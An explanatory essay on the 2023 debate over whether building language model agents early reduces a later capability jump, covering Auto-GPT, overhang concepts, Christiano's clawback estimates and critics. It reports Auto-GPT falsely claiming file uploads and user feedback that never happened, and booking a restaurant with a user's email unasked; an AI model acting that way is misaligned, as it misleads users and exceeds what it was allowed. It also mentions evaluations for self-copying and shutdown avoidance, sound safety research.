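# The overhang argument for advancing language model agents early

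## Language model agents in 2023 and the idea of an overhang

Supporters of the overhang argument in AI safety hold that building better agents from relatively weak language models may reduce the danger from later, stronger models, because the easy improvements then arrive gradually instead of all at once. Critics answer that this work only makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. The dispute took shape in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It also bore on how much the groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities should publish about what agents can do.

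A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. GPT-4 on its own did only this; Fortune (2023) described it as a model that "normally just outputs words". It could draft a marketing campaign, but a person had to carry out each step and make the next request. A language model agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop, so that it can plan, use tools, see the results and act again.

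The program, together with its prompts, memory and tools, is called scaffolding, or in some sources a "harness". AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, calls scaffolding a fuzzy term and usually excludes changes to the model's internals, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers set by training) through further training on selected examples. In a June 2023 overview of agents, Weng (2023) listed planning, memory and tool use as the parts that surround the model. Weng described short-term memory as the text in the prompt and long-term memory as an outside database from which the program retrieves old material when it seems relevant. Tools give the model access to current information or let it run code.

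### How Auto-GPT worked

Auto-GPT drew the most attention of any agent in spring 2023. The developer Toran Bruce Richards launched it in late March, according to VentureBeat's *As AI agents like Auto-GPT speed up generative AI race*. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his complaint that chatbots could not refine their own prompts or automate tasks. The project's own description, *Auto-GPT*, published under Richards's online handle, Significant Gravitas, presents an experimental program that chains together a model's "thoughts" to pursue any goal the user sets, with internet access, file storage, and short-term and long-term memory. Within weeks, Auto-GPT was the top project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

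The user began a session by giving the agent a name, a role and a list of goals. Auto-GPT put these into a prompt, along with a standing instruction that GPT-4 should keep criticising its own behaviour and a summary of what the agent had done so far. Grootendorst points out in *Decoding Auto-GPT* that the summary in the first prompt read only "I was created", because the agent had no history yet. GPT-4 then replied in a fixed format with six fields: Thoughts, Reasoning, Plan, Criticism, Speak and Action. The format follows a prompting method called ReAct, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it names an action. Auto-GPT carried out the command in the Action field, such as a web search, stored the result and sent GPT-4 a new prompt. New tasks went into a queue, which GPT-4 reordered as results came in.

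All of this was ordinary Python code. BabyAGI, a similar program from the same weeks, required even less user input, just one objective and one initial task.

### A three-page website

Tom's Hardware tried both programs in April 2023, and its most successful session shows fairly well what they could and could not do. The reviewer invented a web design company, Geek-in-Chief Designs, and asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website with a home page describing the company, a contact page, and a privacy policy stating that the company does not collect or sell user data. The last goal was to save the pages as HTML files and stop.

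The job took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. By default, Auto-GPT waited for approval before each step, though a user could approve the next hundred with a single command. At the first step, the Thoughts field included a proposal to start with the home page and look at competitors' sites for ideas. The Plan field included handing the HTML files to a second instance through a command called "start_agent". The Criticism field filled with quality rules, including that the privacy policy had to comply with European data protection law and be "absolutely accurate".

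By the end of the run, Auto-GPT had saved three HTML files to disk, which a chatbot alone would not have done, but their contents were poor. The home page described a team of experienced developers and a range of services, none of which the reviewer had mentioned. The privacy policy listed personal data that the company might collect, which contradicted the goal. GPT-4 also wrote about uploading the files to a web server, although Auto-GPT had no login details and, as far as the reviewer knew, no means of transferring files. GPT-4 wrote in the next step of "our successes with FTP(S) transfer", although nothing had been uploaded.

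Something similar happened when the reviewer asked for a Windows tutorial. GPT-4 proposed testing the draft on a sample group of users, and the reviewer gave permission. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the text based on the feedback, although there had been no users. BabyAGI failed differently when asked for five tutorials. It wrote the first, rewrote its whole task list, and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier.

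These failures all occur because each output in a loop becomes part of the next input, so a false sentence about an upload becomes a premise for the next step. A person using a chatbot would notice the error and correct it. Auto-GPT let the user approve the next action but generated no follow-up questions. The reviewer concluded that the loop amplified mistakes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make anyway.

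A second trial was more successful. The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, by the computer science student Clayton O'Dell, describes asking Auto-GPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When Google searches gave nothing suitable, the program changed its own code and tried another search engine. By O'Dell's account, it then used O'Dell's email address to book the table without being asked. AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, received the same request and returned a list of restaurants with a link for reservations. O'Dell does not say whether the two programs used the same version of the model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent's behavior can depend a great deal on the code around the model.

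### Why people saw a gap

Such results could mean that GPT-4 cannot carry out long plans with any wrapper, or that nobody had yet built a decent one. Some of the faults do look like faults of the wrapper. A few lines of code could have kept BabyAGI's task list fixed until it had finished the first item, and checking whether any transfer had taken place would have kept the imaginary upload out of Auto-GPT's memory. The invented company history is harder to blame on the wrapper, since GPT-4 would probably have written much the same text for anyone who asked for a home page and supplied no facts.

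The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the second reading in *On AutoGPT*. He wrote that Auto-GPT had so far achieved next to nothing, apart from some reports of useful market research, and that the successes he knew of were mostly things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do without it. But he noted that the tools were new and that people had not tried the obvious fixes. He thought it would be easy to stop the agents getting stuck in loops, and that memory, focus and task ranking would improve even without any advance in the models. He also expected tinkering to show which tasks were hard for the model itself and which needed only the right scaffolding.

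Early tests gave this some support. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) reports that an Auto-GPT-style agent, adapted with straightforward prompts, beat models designed specifically for the same decision tasks and trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. GPT-4 did best of the language models tested in the loop. *AutoGen* (2023) reports that it was hard to make Auto-GPT follow the instructions of MiniWoB++, a set of small web-browsing tasks, and attributes this to the program's limited extensibility. *AutoGen* presents a competing framework for building agents, so this criticism deserves some discount. Together, the two papers suggest that a loop of this kind could perform respectably when someone had adapted it to the task and badly otherwise. Neither paper measures that gap on open-ended work such as running a business.

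There was also a serious argument that scaffolding could not supply what agents lacked. Zvi reports the writer Sarah Constantin's view that a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay stable when its way of describing the world changes, and that nobody was close to building either. She thought Auto-GPT fell far short of a real agent. Zvi replied that years of tinkering by the whole internet would probably produce stable enough goals, at least to the degree that humans have them, and that causal understanding would come as models improved. Neither had experimental evidence. If Constantin was right, better scaffolding could release little unused capability.

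The uncertainty was awkward for people who test models, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. AISafety.info argues for doing this before release because users will try to make a public model more powerful, and prompts alone do not easily bring out its latent abilities. ARC Evals, a testing group that began inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and was later renamed METR, worked on this basis. In her talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes described writing a small amount of code to turn a language model into something more like an agent. The group then asked whether anyone could get the model, with fine-tuning allowed, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help.

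### What an overhang is

An overhang is a set of unused, easy improvements that a small further investment could quickly turn into capability. People used the term in an older discussion about computer chips before applying it to language model agents.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments forbid larger training runs for six years while chip makers carry on as before, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. When the ban ends, a laboratory with an unchanged budget can buy eight times as much computing power as it could at the start. Because it gets three doublings at once, its first model after the ban may be far stronger than its last one before it. This is the hardware overhang that opponents of a pause in AI development warn about.

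Whether the jump would happen depends on how progress works. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out two simple models in *Cruxes for overhang*. Let f(t) be the capability that laboratories would have reached at time t with no pause, and let the pause last p years. If laboratories catch up, capability after the pause returns to f(t), and all the missed progress arrives at once. If progress resumes at its old rate, capability after the pause is f(t − p), so everything happens p years late and there is no jump. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two but does not claim to know where. It adds that a jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly or laboratories to find a way around it, since the stock stays unused if nobody lifts or evades the ban.

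AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in an earlier sense, unrelated to bans, for a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software for one, so that many more soon follow the first. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 graphics processors for training and perhaps eight to run. On those guesses, the training hardware alone could run 1,250 copies. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers used several others and recommends that people define the term each time or drop it.

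An investment overhang exists where money has been scarce and could quickly become plentiful. *Cruxes for overhang* briefly mentions that a sudden rise in funding could let laboratories scale up training fast, with no ban involved. The same can happen in any neglected line of work, because the first serious budget pays for the easiest improvements.

A software overhang depends on new ideas. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The chips are already in place, and the money may be too, but the missing insight could come next month or in twenty years, so the overhang is very hard to measure from outside.

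An agent overhang is the gap between what a model could do inside a well-built agent and what existing agents get out of it. The gap can grow even if no government halts AI development, because each stronger model improves the best possible agent, while work on scaffolding may lag behind. Better scaffolding can then spread quickly, because developers write it to work with any model and don't need a large computing budget. *The Agency Overhang*, another LessWrong essay, uses its title for a slightly broader gap, between how well models handle short mental tasks and how poorly they carry out long plans. Better scaffolding or a new training method could close that gap, and the essay treats closing it rapidly by either route as dangerous.

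### The two sides in 2023

The debate about what to do took place mainly on LessWrong and its companion site, the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue their makers' intended aims. ARC Evals had a direct stake because its staff built agents to test models and had to decide how much to tell the public about them. The developers of Auto-GPT and similar agents focused mostly on usefulness and novelty, and did not wait for the debate to be settled. According to *The Agency Overhang*, within a day of Auto-GPT's release somebody had instructed a copy to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible.

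Zvi argues that people will turn language models into agents whatever anyone advises, so it is better that they do so now, while models are weak, and have time to notice and correct mistakes as agents gradually become more capable. *The Agency Overhang* argues that models at the level of GPT-4 are already strong enough to make hurried work on agents dangerous, and that the way to limit the overhang is to stop training more powerful models.

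## The argument: easy improvements used now cannot cause a jump later

Zvi gave no numbers in his case for building agents early, but Paul Christiano did in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, posted on 31 July 2023. Christiano, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI in 2021 and later helped incubate ARC Evals, which had asked him to explain publicly why he thought it should share more of what it learned about agents. The overhang argument takes up only a few paragraphs and footnotes of the post, but it contains several separate claims, and a reader can accept some without the rest.

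### From neglect to a jump

In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in scaling up language models, which means training larger ones with more computing power. Christiano argues that if people were investing only millions in agents, and if agents matter a good deal to what AI systems can do overall, then a small additional investment in them could raise overall performance significantly.

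The wording is conditional, and Christiano doesn't estimate how much people spent on agents. Millions may have been too low. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an overview of agents, mentions that the start-up Adept raised $350 million in one funding round. But Adept was also developing its own model, the ACT-1 Action Transformer, so much of that money presumably went into training rather than scaffolding. The argument works about as well at a ratio of a hundred to one as at a thousand to one, as long as spending on agents can grow much faster than spending on models.

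Christiano uses "dry tinder" to describe easy improvements that are left unused and could cause a jump later. Agents fit this description if they are weak because few people have put money or thought into them. But if the models themselves are the problem, as Sarah Constantin's objection implies, few easy improvements remain. Christiano partly agrees, since he expects the success of agents to depend to a significant extent on technical factors, however much people invest.

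A jump also requires the neglect to end quickly. Christiano expects investment in agents to rise fast as the incentives rise, but he offers little support for this in the post. Zvi had argued the point at more length that spring. Constantin thought the financial incentives to solve the hard problems of agency were not so strong. Zvi could imagine those problems taking far longer to solve than he expected, but not a lack of people willing to pay for a solution. He predicted that once agents worked, there would be growing economic pressure to deploy more of them and give them more authority. Better models add to this pressure because the same scaffolding makes more money with a stronger model.

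The last premise is that the supply of easy improvements is limited. Once somebody has fixed Auto-GPT's imaginary uploads, a developer in 2027 can't gain from the same fix and, even with more money, would have to start on harder problems. Besides improvements to general-purpose agents, Christiano counts the investment that each field needs before an agent becomes a valuable product in it. For example, an agent for insurance claims needs connections to the insurer's databases and trials on real claims, and somebody has to do most of that work whether the underlying model is GPT-4 or something far stronger.

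He also gives a historical example that is relevant to the premise, although he uses it for a different purpose. By Christiano's account, people independently came up with chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor. It did not spread more widely then, apparently because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not yet work very well. So an easy improvement can go largely unused for some time. The example is an imperfect fit, though, because chain of thought seems to have needed better models and wider access, and a larger budget for scaffolding would not have supplied either.

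Suppose, using invented numbers, that good scaffolding adds as much capability as six months of progress in the models. If developers build it in 2023, capability rises by that amount while the models are weak, and afterwards grows only as fast as the models improve. If nobody builds it until 2027, and a dozen well-funded teams then do so in a month, six months' worth of progress arrives in one month on top of much stronger models. Capability in 2028 is the same in both cases, but building the scaffolding early avoids the sudden jump in 2027.

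In practice, some work takes calendar time however much money is available. For example, a team may have to watch users break one version before it can design the next. Christiano allows for some dependence on this "serial time". Where it applies, a developer who starts a day sooner finishes a day sooner, so early work does bring later capabilities forward.

### What a day costs and what comes back

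Christiano guesses that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day, slower progress later would cancel 0.5 days of that gain. He calls the canceled time clawback, and he is sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. In the two AI Impacts models of a pause, clawback is 1 if labs catch up completely and 0 if progress resumes at its old rate.

With a clawback of 0.5, speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later, so powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner. If all days counted equally, anyone who wants more time to prepare should refuse this trade at every value in Christiano's range. He therefore also needs to claim that a later day is worth more than a present one. He guesses that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is probably worth about two days now, and in many cases much more.

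Christiano does not combine the guesses in a formula. The following is a reconstruction. Let c be the clawback, and let v be the value of a later day, measured in present days. Speeding up by one day costs one present day and returns c later days, each worth v:

**net value = c × v − 1**

The formula follows from splitting the time available for preparation into an early period of A days with weak systems and a late period of B days with powerful ones. Without a speed-up, that time is worth A + vB. A one-day speed-up shortens the early period to A − 1 days and lengthens the late one to B + c days, so the time is worth (A − 1) + v(B + c). The difference is cv − 1. For example, if A = 1,000, B = 200, v = 2 and c = 0.5, speeding progress up by ten days leaves 990 early days and 205 late ones. The total time is five days shorter but still worth 1,400 present days.

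| Clawback (c) | Later day worth 1 present day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a later day is worth two present ones (v = 2), a clawback of 0 loses a whole day, Christiano's central guess of 0.5 breaks even, and 0.9 gains 0.8 of a day. If v is 4, a clawback of 0.5 gains a full day. Early agent work breaks even when the clawback c equals 1/v, so it has to return a quarter of a day when v is 4 and an eighth when v is 8.

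Christiano concludes that the sign is ambiguous, but later in the post he writes that losing a day now and getting half a day back would probably be a positive trade. Under the formula, that is true only if v is above 2. He may well have meant this, since he allowed that a later day could be worth much more than two days now. The result is still sensitive to small changes. If every clawback between 0 and 0.9 is equally likely, for example, the average is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.1 at v = 2.

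Christiano had made a similar argument six months earlier about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Critics said that safety researchers who developed RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) replied that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang. People would underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first and then more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. For someone who delays progress by a day, the formula reverses to 1 − cv, so losing most of the benefit means that cv is between 0.5 and 1. His central figures for agents give a cv of exactly 1.

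The formula counts only days and gives no extra weight to surprise, which mattered a great deal to Zvi. He wanted people to run experiments on agents at every stage so they would know how much damage each generation could do. Someone who thinks a sudden jump is worse than the same progress spread over a year, even with equal preparation time, should add something to the positive side, though the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

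### Why a later day might be worth more

Christiano gives a technical reason and a political one. He expects technical work on risk to increase radically as AI systems become risky. Researchers will then be able to study failures in the laboratory, on systems that closely resemble the ones they worry about. Auto-GPT had trouble describing a web design company, so researchers could learn only a limited amount from it about dangerous agents.

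The political reason is that governments mostly react to what AI systems can already do. Christiano thought that one extra day for policy work in 2023 would be far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two doublings would make v 4, and three would make it 8. His views on policy therefore support early agent work more strongly than his figure for technical research does.

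In a footnote, he mentioned the objection that nearly all useful policy research may come from altruists who would work on AI whether or not the danger had become concrete. In that case, an extra day in 2030 would yield about as much as an extra day in 2023. He did not find this very plausible, because the quantity and quality of such research had both grown.

In the RLHF post, Christiano applies the same reasoning to the past. He made a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He did not consider this a major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk took place in any given week of 2018. The reasoning also defends his own past work, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want support for v from someone else.

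AI systems may eventually do a large share of the research, so that far more gets done in a day. Christiano argues that this makes later time more valuable but also harder to get back, and that the two effects cancel. Suppose research runs ten times as fast in the late period. A late day is then worth ten times as much, so v rises tenfold. But at that pace, developers would have needed only a tenth as many days to find an easy improvement they have already used up, so c falls tenfold and c × v stays the same. The cancellation is exact only if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. If safety research gains less, early agent work looks worse than it does in his figures.

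### Why agents and not chips

Christiano points out that clawback must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, with none of that time regained later. If speeding up agents has a clawback of half a day, some other kind of progress must have negative clawback, meaning that speeding it up loses extra time later.

To illustrate the constraint with invented shares, suppose agents contribute a tenth of current AI progress, other software four tenths and computing power the remaining half. If clawback is 0.5 for agents and 0.25 for other software, it must be −0.3 for computing power, since 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0. A clawback of −0.3 means that a day gained through better chips grows into 1.3 days by the time powerful AI arrives. At v = 2, the net value is −1.6, so the same person could be neutral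 about agents and firmly against faster chip development.

That is close to Christiano's position. He expects clawback to be above zero where investment is low, because a small field can expand more easily later, and below zero where investment is already high. He guesses that clawback is probably above zero for all software progress and all investment specific to machine learning, and that it is well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power. He does not explain why it is so low for hardware. A likely reason is that more computing power makes later software advances more productive, while chip factories are slow to expand however much money is spent.

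Christiano argues that if AI laboratories bought all the available graphics processors in 2023, they would get an immediate boost from training bigger models the following year. The next boost would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to produce more processors, and the one after that for new factories. Buying existing chips uses up a stock, much as early work on agents does. For this reason he applies the overhang argument, to some extent, to most AI investment in 2023, and he gives it as a major reason he valued slowing AI down less than others did. But he thought it mattered more for agents than for hardware spending or for making the models themselves more efficient.

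In *AI #23: Fundamental Problems with RLHF*, published three days after Christiano's post, Zvi mostly agreed that an agent overhang would be dangerous, but he called the wider point about overhangs a modest consideration. He argued that chip production and improvement don't follow a fixed schedule. If laboratories use up the supply of chips faster, manufacturers see the demand and make more and better chips sooner. On that view, buying chips now slows later progress only a little, and could even speed it up.

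A version of Zvi's reply also applies to agents, because a successful agent attracts money to the model inside it. Christiano accepts this, and expects progress in agents to raise investment in machine learning as a whole, which can leave less time to react to risk. The simple formula omits this effect. To include it, suppose, again with invented figures, that each day of progress in agents attracts enough money for another half day of progress in the models, and that this extra progress has a clawback of 0.25. At v = 2, the half day contributes 0.5 × (0.25 × 2 − 1) = −0.25, so Christiano's central case goes from breaking even to losing a quarter of a day.

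### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano illustrates the argument in a footnote about AI investment in general. He imagines that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more computers, though worse ones. He thinks this would have reduced risk on net, even though a model that capable would have existed about a decade early.

Christiano argues that laboratories would already have been spending heavily, so they could not easily have built a much stronger model by spending more. At the same price for computing power, a training run a hundred times as large would have cost $25 billion. Further progress would have required a great deal of human labour and been easier for governments to regulate. AI would also have occupied a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving room for fewer additional copies. If AI systems then began to improve AI, he thinks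 the resulting feedback loop would plausibly have run several times more slowly.

Building GPT-4 in 2012 would have removed ten years in which people could have prepared. Christiano judges, without offering a calculation, that the growth in preparedness between 2012 and 2022 was not worth more than the slower progress that would have followed. But progress may not have slowed, because the larger research community needed to build GPT-4 in 2012 would presumably have kept working afterwards. The example is best read as expressing his view that the years before 2022 contributed little to safety.

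Christiano does not apply this conclusion to 2023. By then he was more ambivalent about general acceleration and thought it negative in expectation. Society had begun to invest much more in understanding and adapting to the AI it already had. Laboratories were also on track to scale up by another factor of 100,000, at a speed he found distressing.

In terms of the formula, a present day had become more valuable, so v had fallen. It should keep falling as powerful systems get closer, and if the present is already part of the dangerous period, v is 1 and early work is a net loss at any clawback below 1. Clawback from agents should also fall once investors have noticed them and the easy work is done. If this reading is right, the argument could have been sound for an agent built in 2023 and unsound for one built two or three years later.

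### How far Christiano took the argument

Christiano was ambivalent about the net effect of improving agents' design, though he tentatively guessed that it was positive. He would have hesitated to accelerate agents deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged anyone from trying. He thought it would achieve very little for the effort, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements and putting them into practice. If a safety researcher's new scaffolding would have appeared elsewhere a week later, the day lost and the time regained both shrink to almost nothing.

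In the post, Christiano used the argument for a more modest purpose, to address the worry that publishing test results would help developers build better agents. If better agents are roughly neutral for safety, helping developers build them would do little harm. He added that he was speaking only for himself and that the post was not a complete or convincing argument for his beliefs.

Christiano also favoured agents for a separate reason. He thought a system working in steps that people can read and understand should be safer than an equally capable system that does everything inside one large model. The overhang argument does not depend on this claim, and Christiano wrote that he would have felt ambivalent about speeding agents up even if they had no relevance to safety.

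Christiano thought his position would be stronger if existing models could already transform society when built into the right agent. The overwhelming priority would then be to notice the overhang and slow down progress past GPT-4, while getting as much useful work as possible out of models that were still relatively safe. He would have agreed with *The Agency Overhang* about holding back stronger models, but he would also have wanted to put agents built on GPT-4 to work.

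The calculation depends on clawback from agents being positive. Christiano knew that some people believed it was negative because progress has momentum, so a day gained now leads to more days gained later. He thought that theoretical analysis and the previous ten years of AI both strongly supported his view, but he granted that the issue was not completely straightforward. He left the analysis out because it would have been too long a digression.

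## The counterargument that agent work brings danger forward

In April 2023, three months before Christiano published his estimates, *The Agency Overhang* described much the same gap but drew the opposite conclusion. The essay defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments.

An agent that combined GPT-4's quick abilities with good planning would be much better at acquiring money and computing power, manipulating large groups of people and improving itself. People used to clumsy agents could easily underestimate how soon such a dangerous agent would follow, whether its planning ability came from training or from scaffolding.

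Christiano could have accepted most of this, but he disagrees about how better agents would affect the risk. He thinks they would use up neglected improvements that might otherwise cause a jump later, so he is roughly neutral about them on balance. *The Agency Overhang* claims that the overhang already exists, so building a really good agent around GPT-4 would cause the jump that early work is supposed to prevent. Larger models increase the overhang further, so the essay recommends pausing large training runs.

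Research on agents would continue, but with models like GPT-3. Researchers would work under strict security, use tools to inspect the models' internal workings, and keep their results on agents' capabilities unpublished. They would study how an agent's goals form and change under different kinds of training, and move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if they could show they understood the weaker systems. The essay concedes that goals are probably far easier to understand in a moderately clever agent than in a very clever one. That is a problem for both this plan and Zvi's, since he too hoped that people would learn from weak agents how to handle strong ones.

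The plan needs both a pause in training larger models and restraint on agent work. If laboratories keep training larger models while cautious people stay away from agents, the gap grows and somebody less cautious closes it. The essay does not discuss what careful researchers should do in that case, which is the one Christiano's calculation addresses. Writing his guesses as net value = cv − 1, where c is the clawback and v is the value of a later day measured in present days, makes it easier to see how much each objection to early agent work would change the result.

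### Scaffolding fits the next model too

Scaffolding works with any model, so work on GPT-4 agents in 2023 also strengthens later models, and a new model can become a capable agent on the day of its release. One reader of *The Agency Overhang*, who had tested Auto-GPT and looked at its code, expected it to plan very well after some small refinements and a switch to a version of GPT-4 that could take in about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

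Whether this is a reason against early work depends on how long the scaffolding would have taken to build later. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that good scaffolding is worth six months of progress in the models, and that a new model in 2027 will be dangerous only with such scaffolding around it. If the scaffolding already exists, the danger arrives with the model. If it does not, the danger arrives L months later, when somebody has finished building it. Early work has then moved progress forward by six months in 2023 but by only L months in 2027, so the clawback is:

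**c = 1 − L/6**

If a dozen well-funded teams would need one month, c is about 0.83, and at v = 2 early work gains two thirds of a day for each day of speed-up. If they would need three months, c is 0.5, which is Christiano's central guess. If the work takes six months whoever does it and whenever they start, c is 0 and the objection is fully correct, because early work then removes six months in which people could have studied a strong model that was not yet a strong agent.

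L could be short, because a model that writes good code might keep improving its own scaffolding without the large computing budget that training requires. The essay's author worried about this and hesitated to mention it, then searched online and found people already trying it with Auto-GPT. The author expects little from such attempts while models remain far worse than human programmers. But if a stronger model could do the job in days, holding back human-written scaffolding would delay it by hardly any time.

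Early scaffolding also lets a laboratory learn more about a model before releasing it. *The Agency Overhang* warns that rigorous tests of a bare model cannot guarantee safety, because GPT-5, then still hypothetical, might pose little risk alone but show dangerous capabilities inside a powerful scaffold. A laboratory that already has the scaffold can test for these capabilities before release instead of risking that customers discover them first. This is probably the best reply to the objection, though it works only if laboratories run such tests and hold back the models that fail.

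### Success attracts money and talent

A convincing agent attracts investors, programmers and customers, and their later work may bring powerful AI forward by more than the original improvement did. The clawback is then negative. For example, if a day gained now grows into a day and a half by the time powerful AI arrives, c is −0.5. Each day of speed-up then loses the equivalent of two present days at v = 2, and three at v = 4. The high value of later time, which is Christiano's main reason for tolerating early work, becomes a reason to avoid it.

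In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano responds by citing the record of the previous ten years, and adds that he hasn't really seen anyone set out the opposing case. That record is hard to interpret because investment and progress both rose, and nobody can observe how progress would have gone without the early investment.

Elsewhere in the post, Christiano argued that each new enthusiast sped up AI progress less than the last, because many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could and were running short of other things they needed, such as computing power and trained scientists. He also thought that people with the most extreme fears about acceleration gave each cause too much credit. For instance, if press coverage, newly trained researchers, published ideas and a popular product each explained 40% of the variation in the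 pace of progress, together they would explain 160% of it.

This claim is compatible with the overhang argument, which assumes that agents were short of money, if spending on models had reached sharply diminishing returns and spending on agents had not. New money for agents would then use up easy improvements, and money that spilled over into larger models would achieve little.

But the shortages were temporary. A successful agent in 2023 could lead investors to fund chip factories and data centres that would open several years later, and lead students to train for the field. Diminishing returns limit what extra money can do this year, but they are much weaker evidence about what it can do in five. Christiano's reply is fairly strong against the claim that a popular agent would speed everything up immediately. It is weaker against the claim that the effects would compound slowly, which would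 make c negative by the time powerful systems arrive.

### If the next jump is already dangerous

Christiano's trade of time now for time later helps only if people survive the next large advance and can use the time they gained. One reader who found his post partly persuasive thought there was a real chance that the next advance would produce a misaligned system capable of killing everyone, in which case slower progress afterwards would be worthless.

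To include this in the formula, let p be the probability that no useful later period exists. The expected return from each day of speed-up shrinks accordingly:

**net value = (1 − p) × c × v − 1**

Early work breaks even when p equals 1 − 1/(cv). With Christiano's central figures, cv is 1, so any chance of immediate disaster makes early work a net loss. If v is 4, early work remains worthwhile until p reaches 0.5 when c is 0.5, and until about 0.72 when c is 0.9. These thresholds are too high, because if the next advance is fatal, people can prevent it only in the days before it, and losing one of those days does more harm than usual.

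Christiano addresses a related possibility in another footnote to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. If language model agents turned out to carry new risks as large as the ones he already worried about, he would be even more excited about exploring them soon. He would also be even more sceptical about buying time for alignment research, since that research would apparently have been aimed at the wrong problem. In that case, a day of research now is worth less, because researchers would use it poorly until they had seen the real danger. But exploring agents early does not help if the danger first becomes clear through a disaster.

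The answer therefore depends on whether the dangerous jump would come from a larger model or from adding good planning to GPT-4. In the first case, agents built on GPT-4 could give a warning while doing relatively little harm. In the second, building the agent is the hazard. Auto-GPT's imaginary file uploads suggest that the agents of spring 2023 were a long way from the second case. But *The Agency Overhang* was concerned with what better scaffolding and further training might do. It suggested that fine-tuning a model to behave more coherently inside a scaffold could improve agents significantly, though its author knew of nobody who had done so. It called for AI companies to stop the public from trying this, and to hold off themselves until they could run such experiments carefully.

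A high p is also a reason to oppose larger models, which would probably produce a bigger jump than a better Auto-GPT would. Someone who thinks p is high and expects training to continue anyway has no good option in the formula, because both the present days and the later ones are running out.

### Agents that learn their own way of working

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether scaffolding was the easy improvement that mattered. He expected laboratories to produce agents mainly by end-to-end training in complicated, game-like environments, where a model is rewarded for completing whole tasks and learns its own way of working. He argued that training on human ratings already favoured short answers and so pushed models to plan internally instead of in visible steps. He thought end-to-end training was the fastest route to capable agents and one of the worst for auditing or aligning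 them.

The weakness of elaborate scaffolding in mid-2023 supported Habryka's argument. He accepted that good prompts helped, but doubted the benefit of splitting a task among separate processes and combining their answers, as Auto-GPT tried to do. He had looked for a reasonably natural task on which this beat a well-written prompt, but knew of none.

Another participant offered Voyager as an example. Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to act in it. It did much better than Auto-GPT, and tests that removed parts of its scaffolding showed that those parts mattered. The participant also pointed out that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody will assemble a passable scaffold before a trained agent does well. Habryka agreed that Voyager was a good example, but he wondered whether people built such systems largely because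 they couldn't train the model themselves. He guessed that OpenAI would approach the same problem with a lot of reinforcement learning and perhaps a little simple scaffolding.

Christiano disagreed with Habryka about the trend. He admitted that complex agents had added only a small amount so far, but he expected the gap between a model's immediate answers and its performance with written reasoning and tools to widen. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among processes that each see only part of the material would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and that models trained that way would keep using steps that at least looked comprehensible to people. Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference and written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how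 a model reached its answer.

If Habryka was right, the clawback from scaffolding may be high. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano writes that understanding scaffolded agents has at best marginal relevance to systems trained end to end. He expects the "bitter lesson" to apply strongly to those systems. This is computer scientist Rich Sutton's phrase for his observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human insight. If trained agents make the scaffolding of 2023 obsolete, that scaffolding does not change when powerful agents arrive. All the time gained early is then canceled later, and c is 1.

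The objection instead implies a lower v. Christiano valued later days partly because researchers would then study systems that closely resembled the dangerous ones. If an agent plans in readable English because somebody programmed it to, researchers can learn only a limited amount from it about an agent that developed its own methods in training. If a day with such a system is worth no more than a present day, v is 1 and early work gains nothing. The jump also remains possible, because nobody has used up the easy improvements to training that could cause it.

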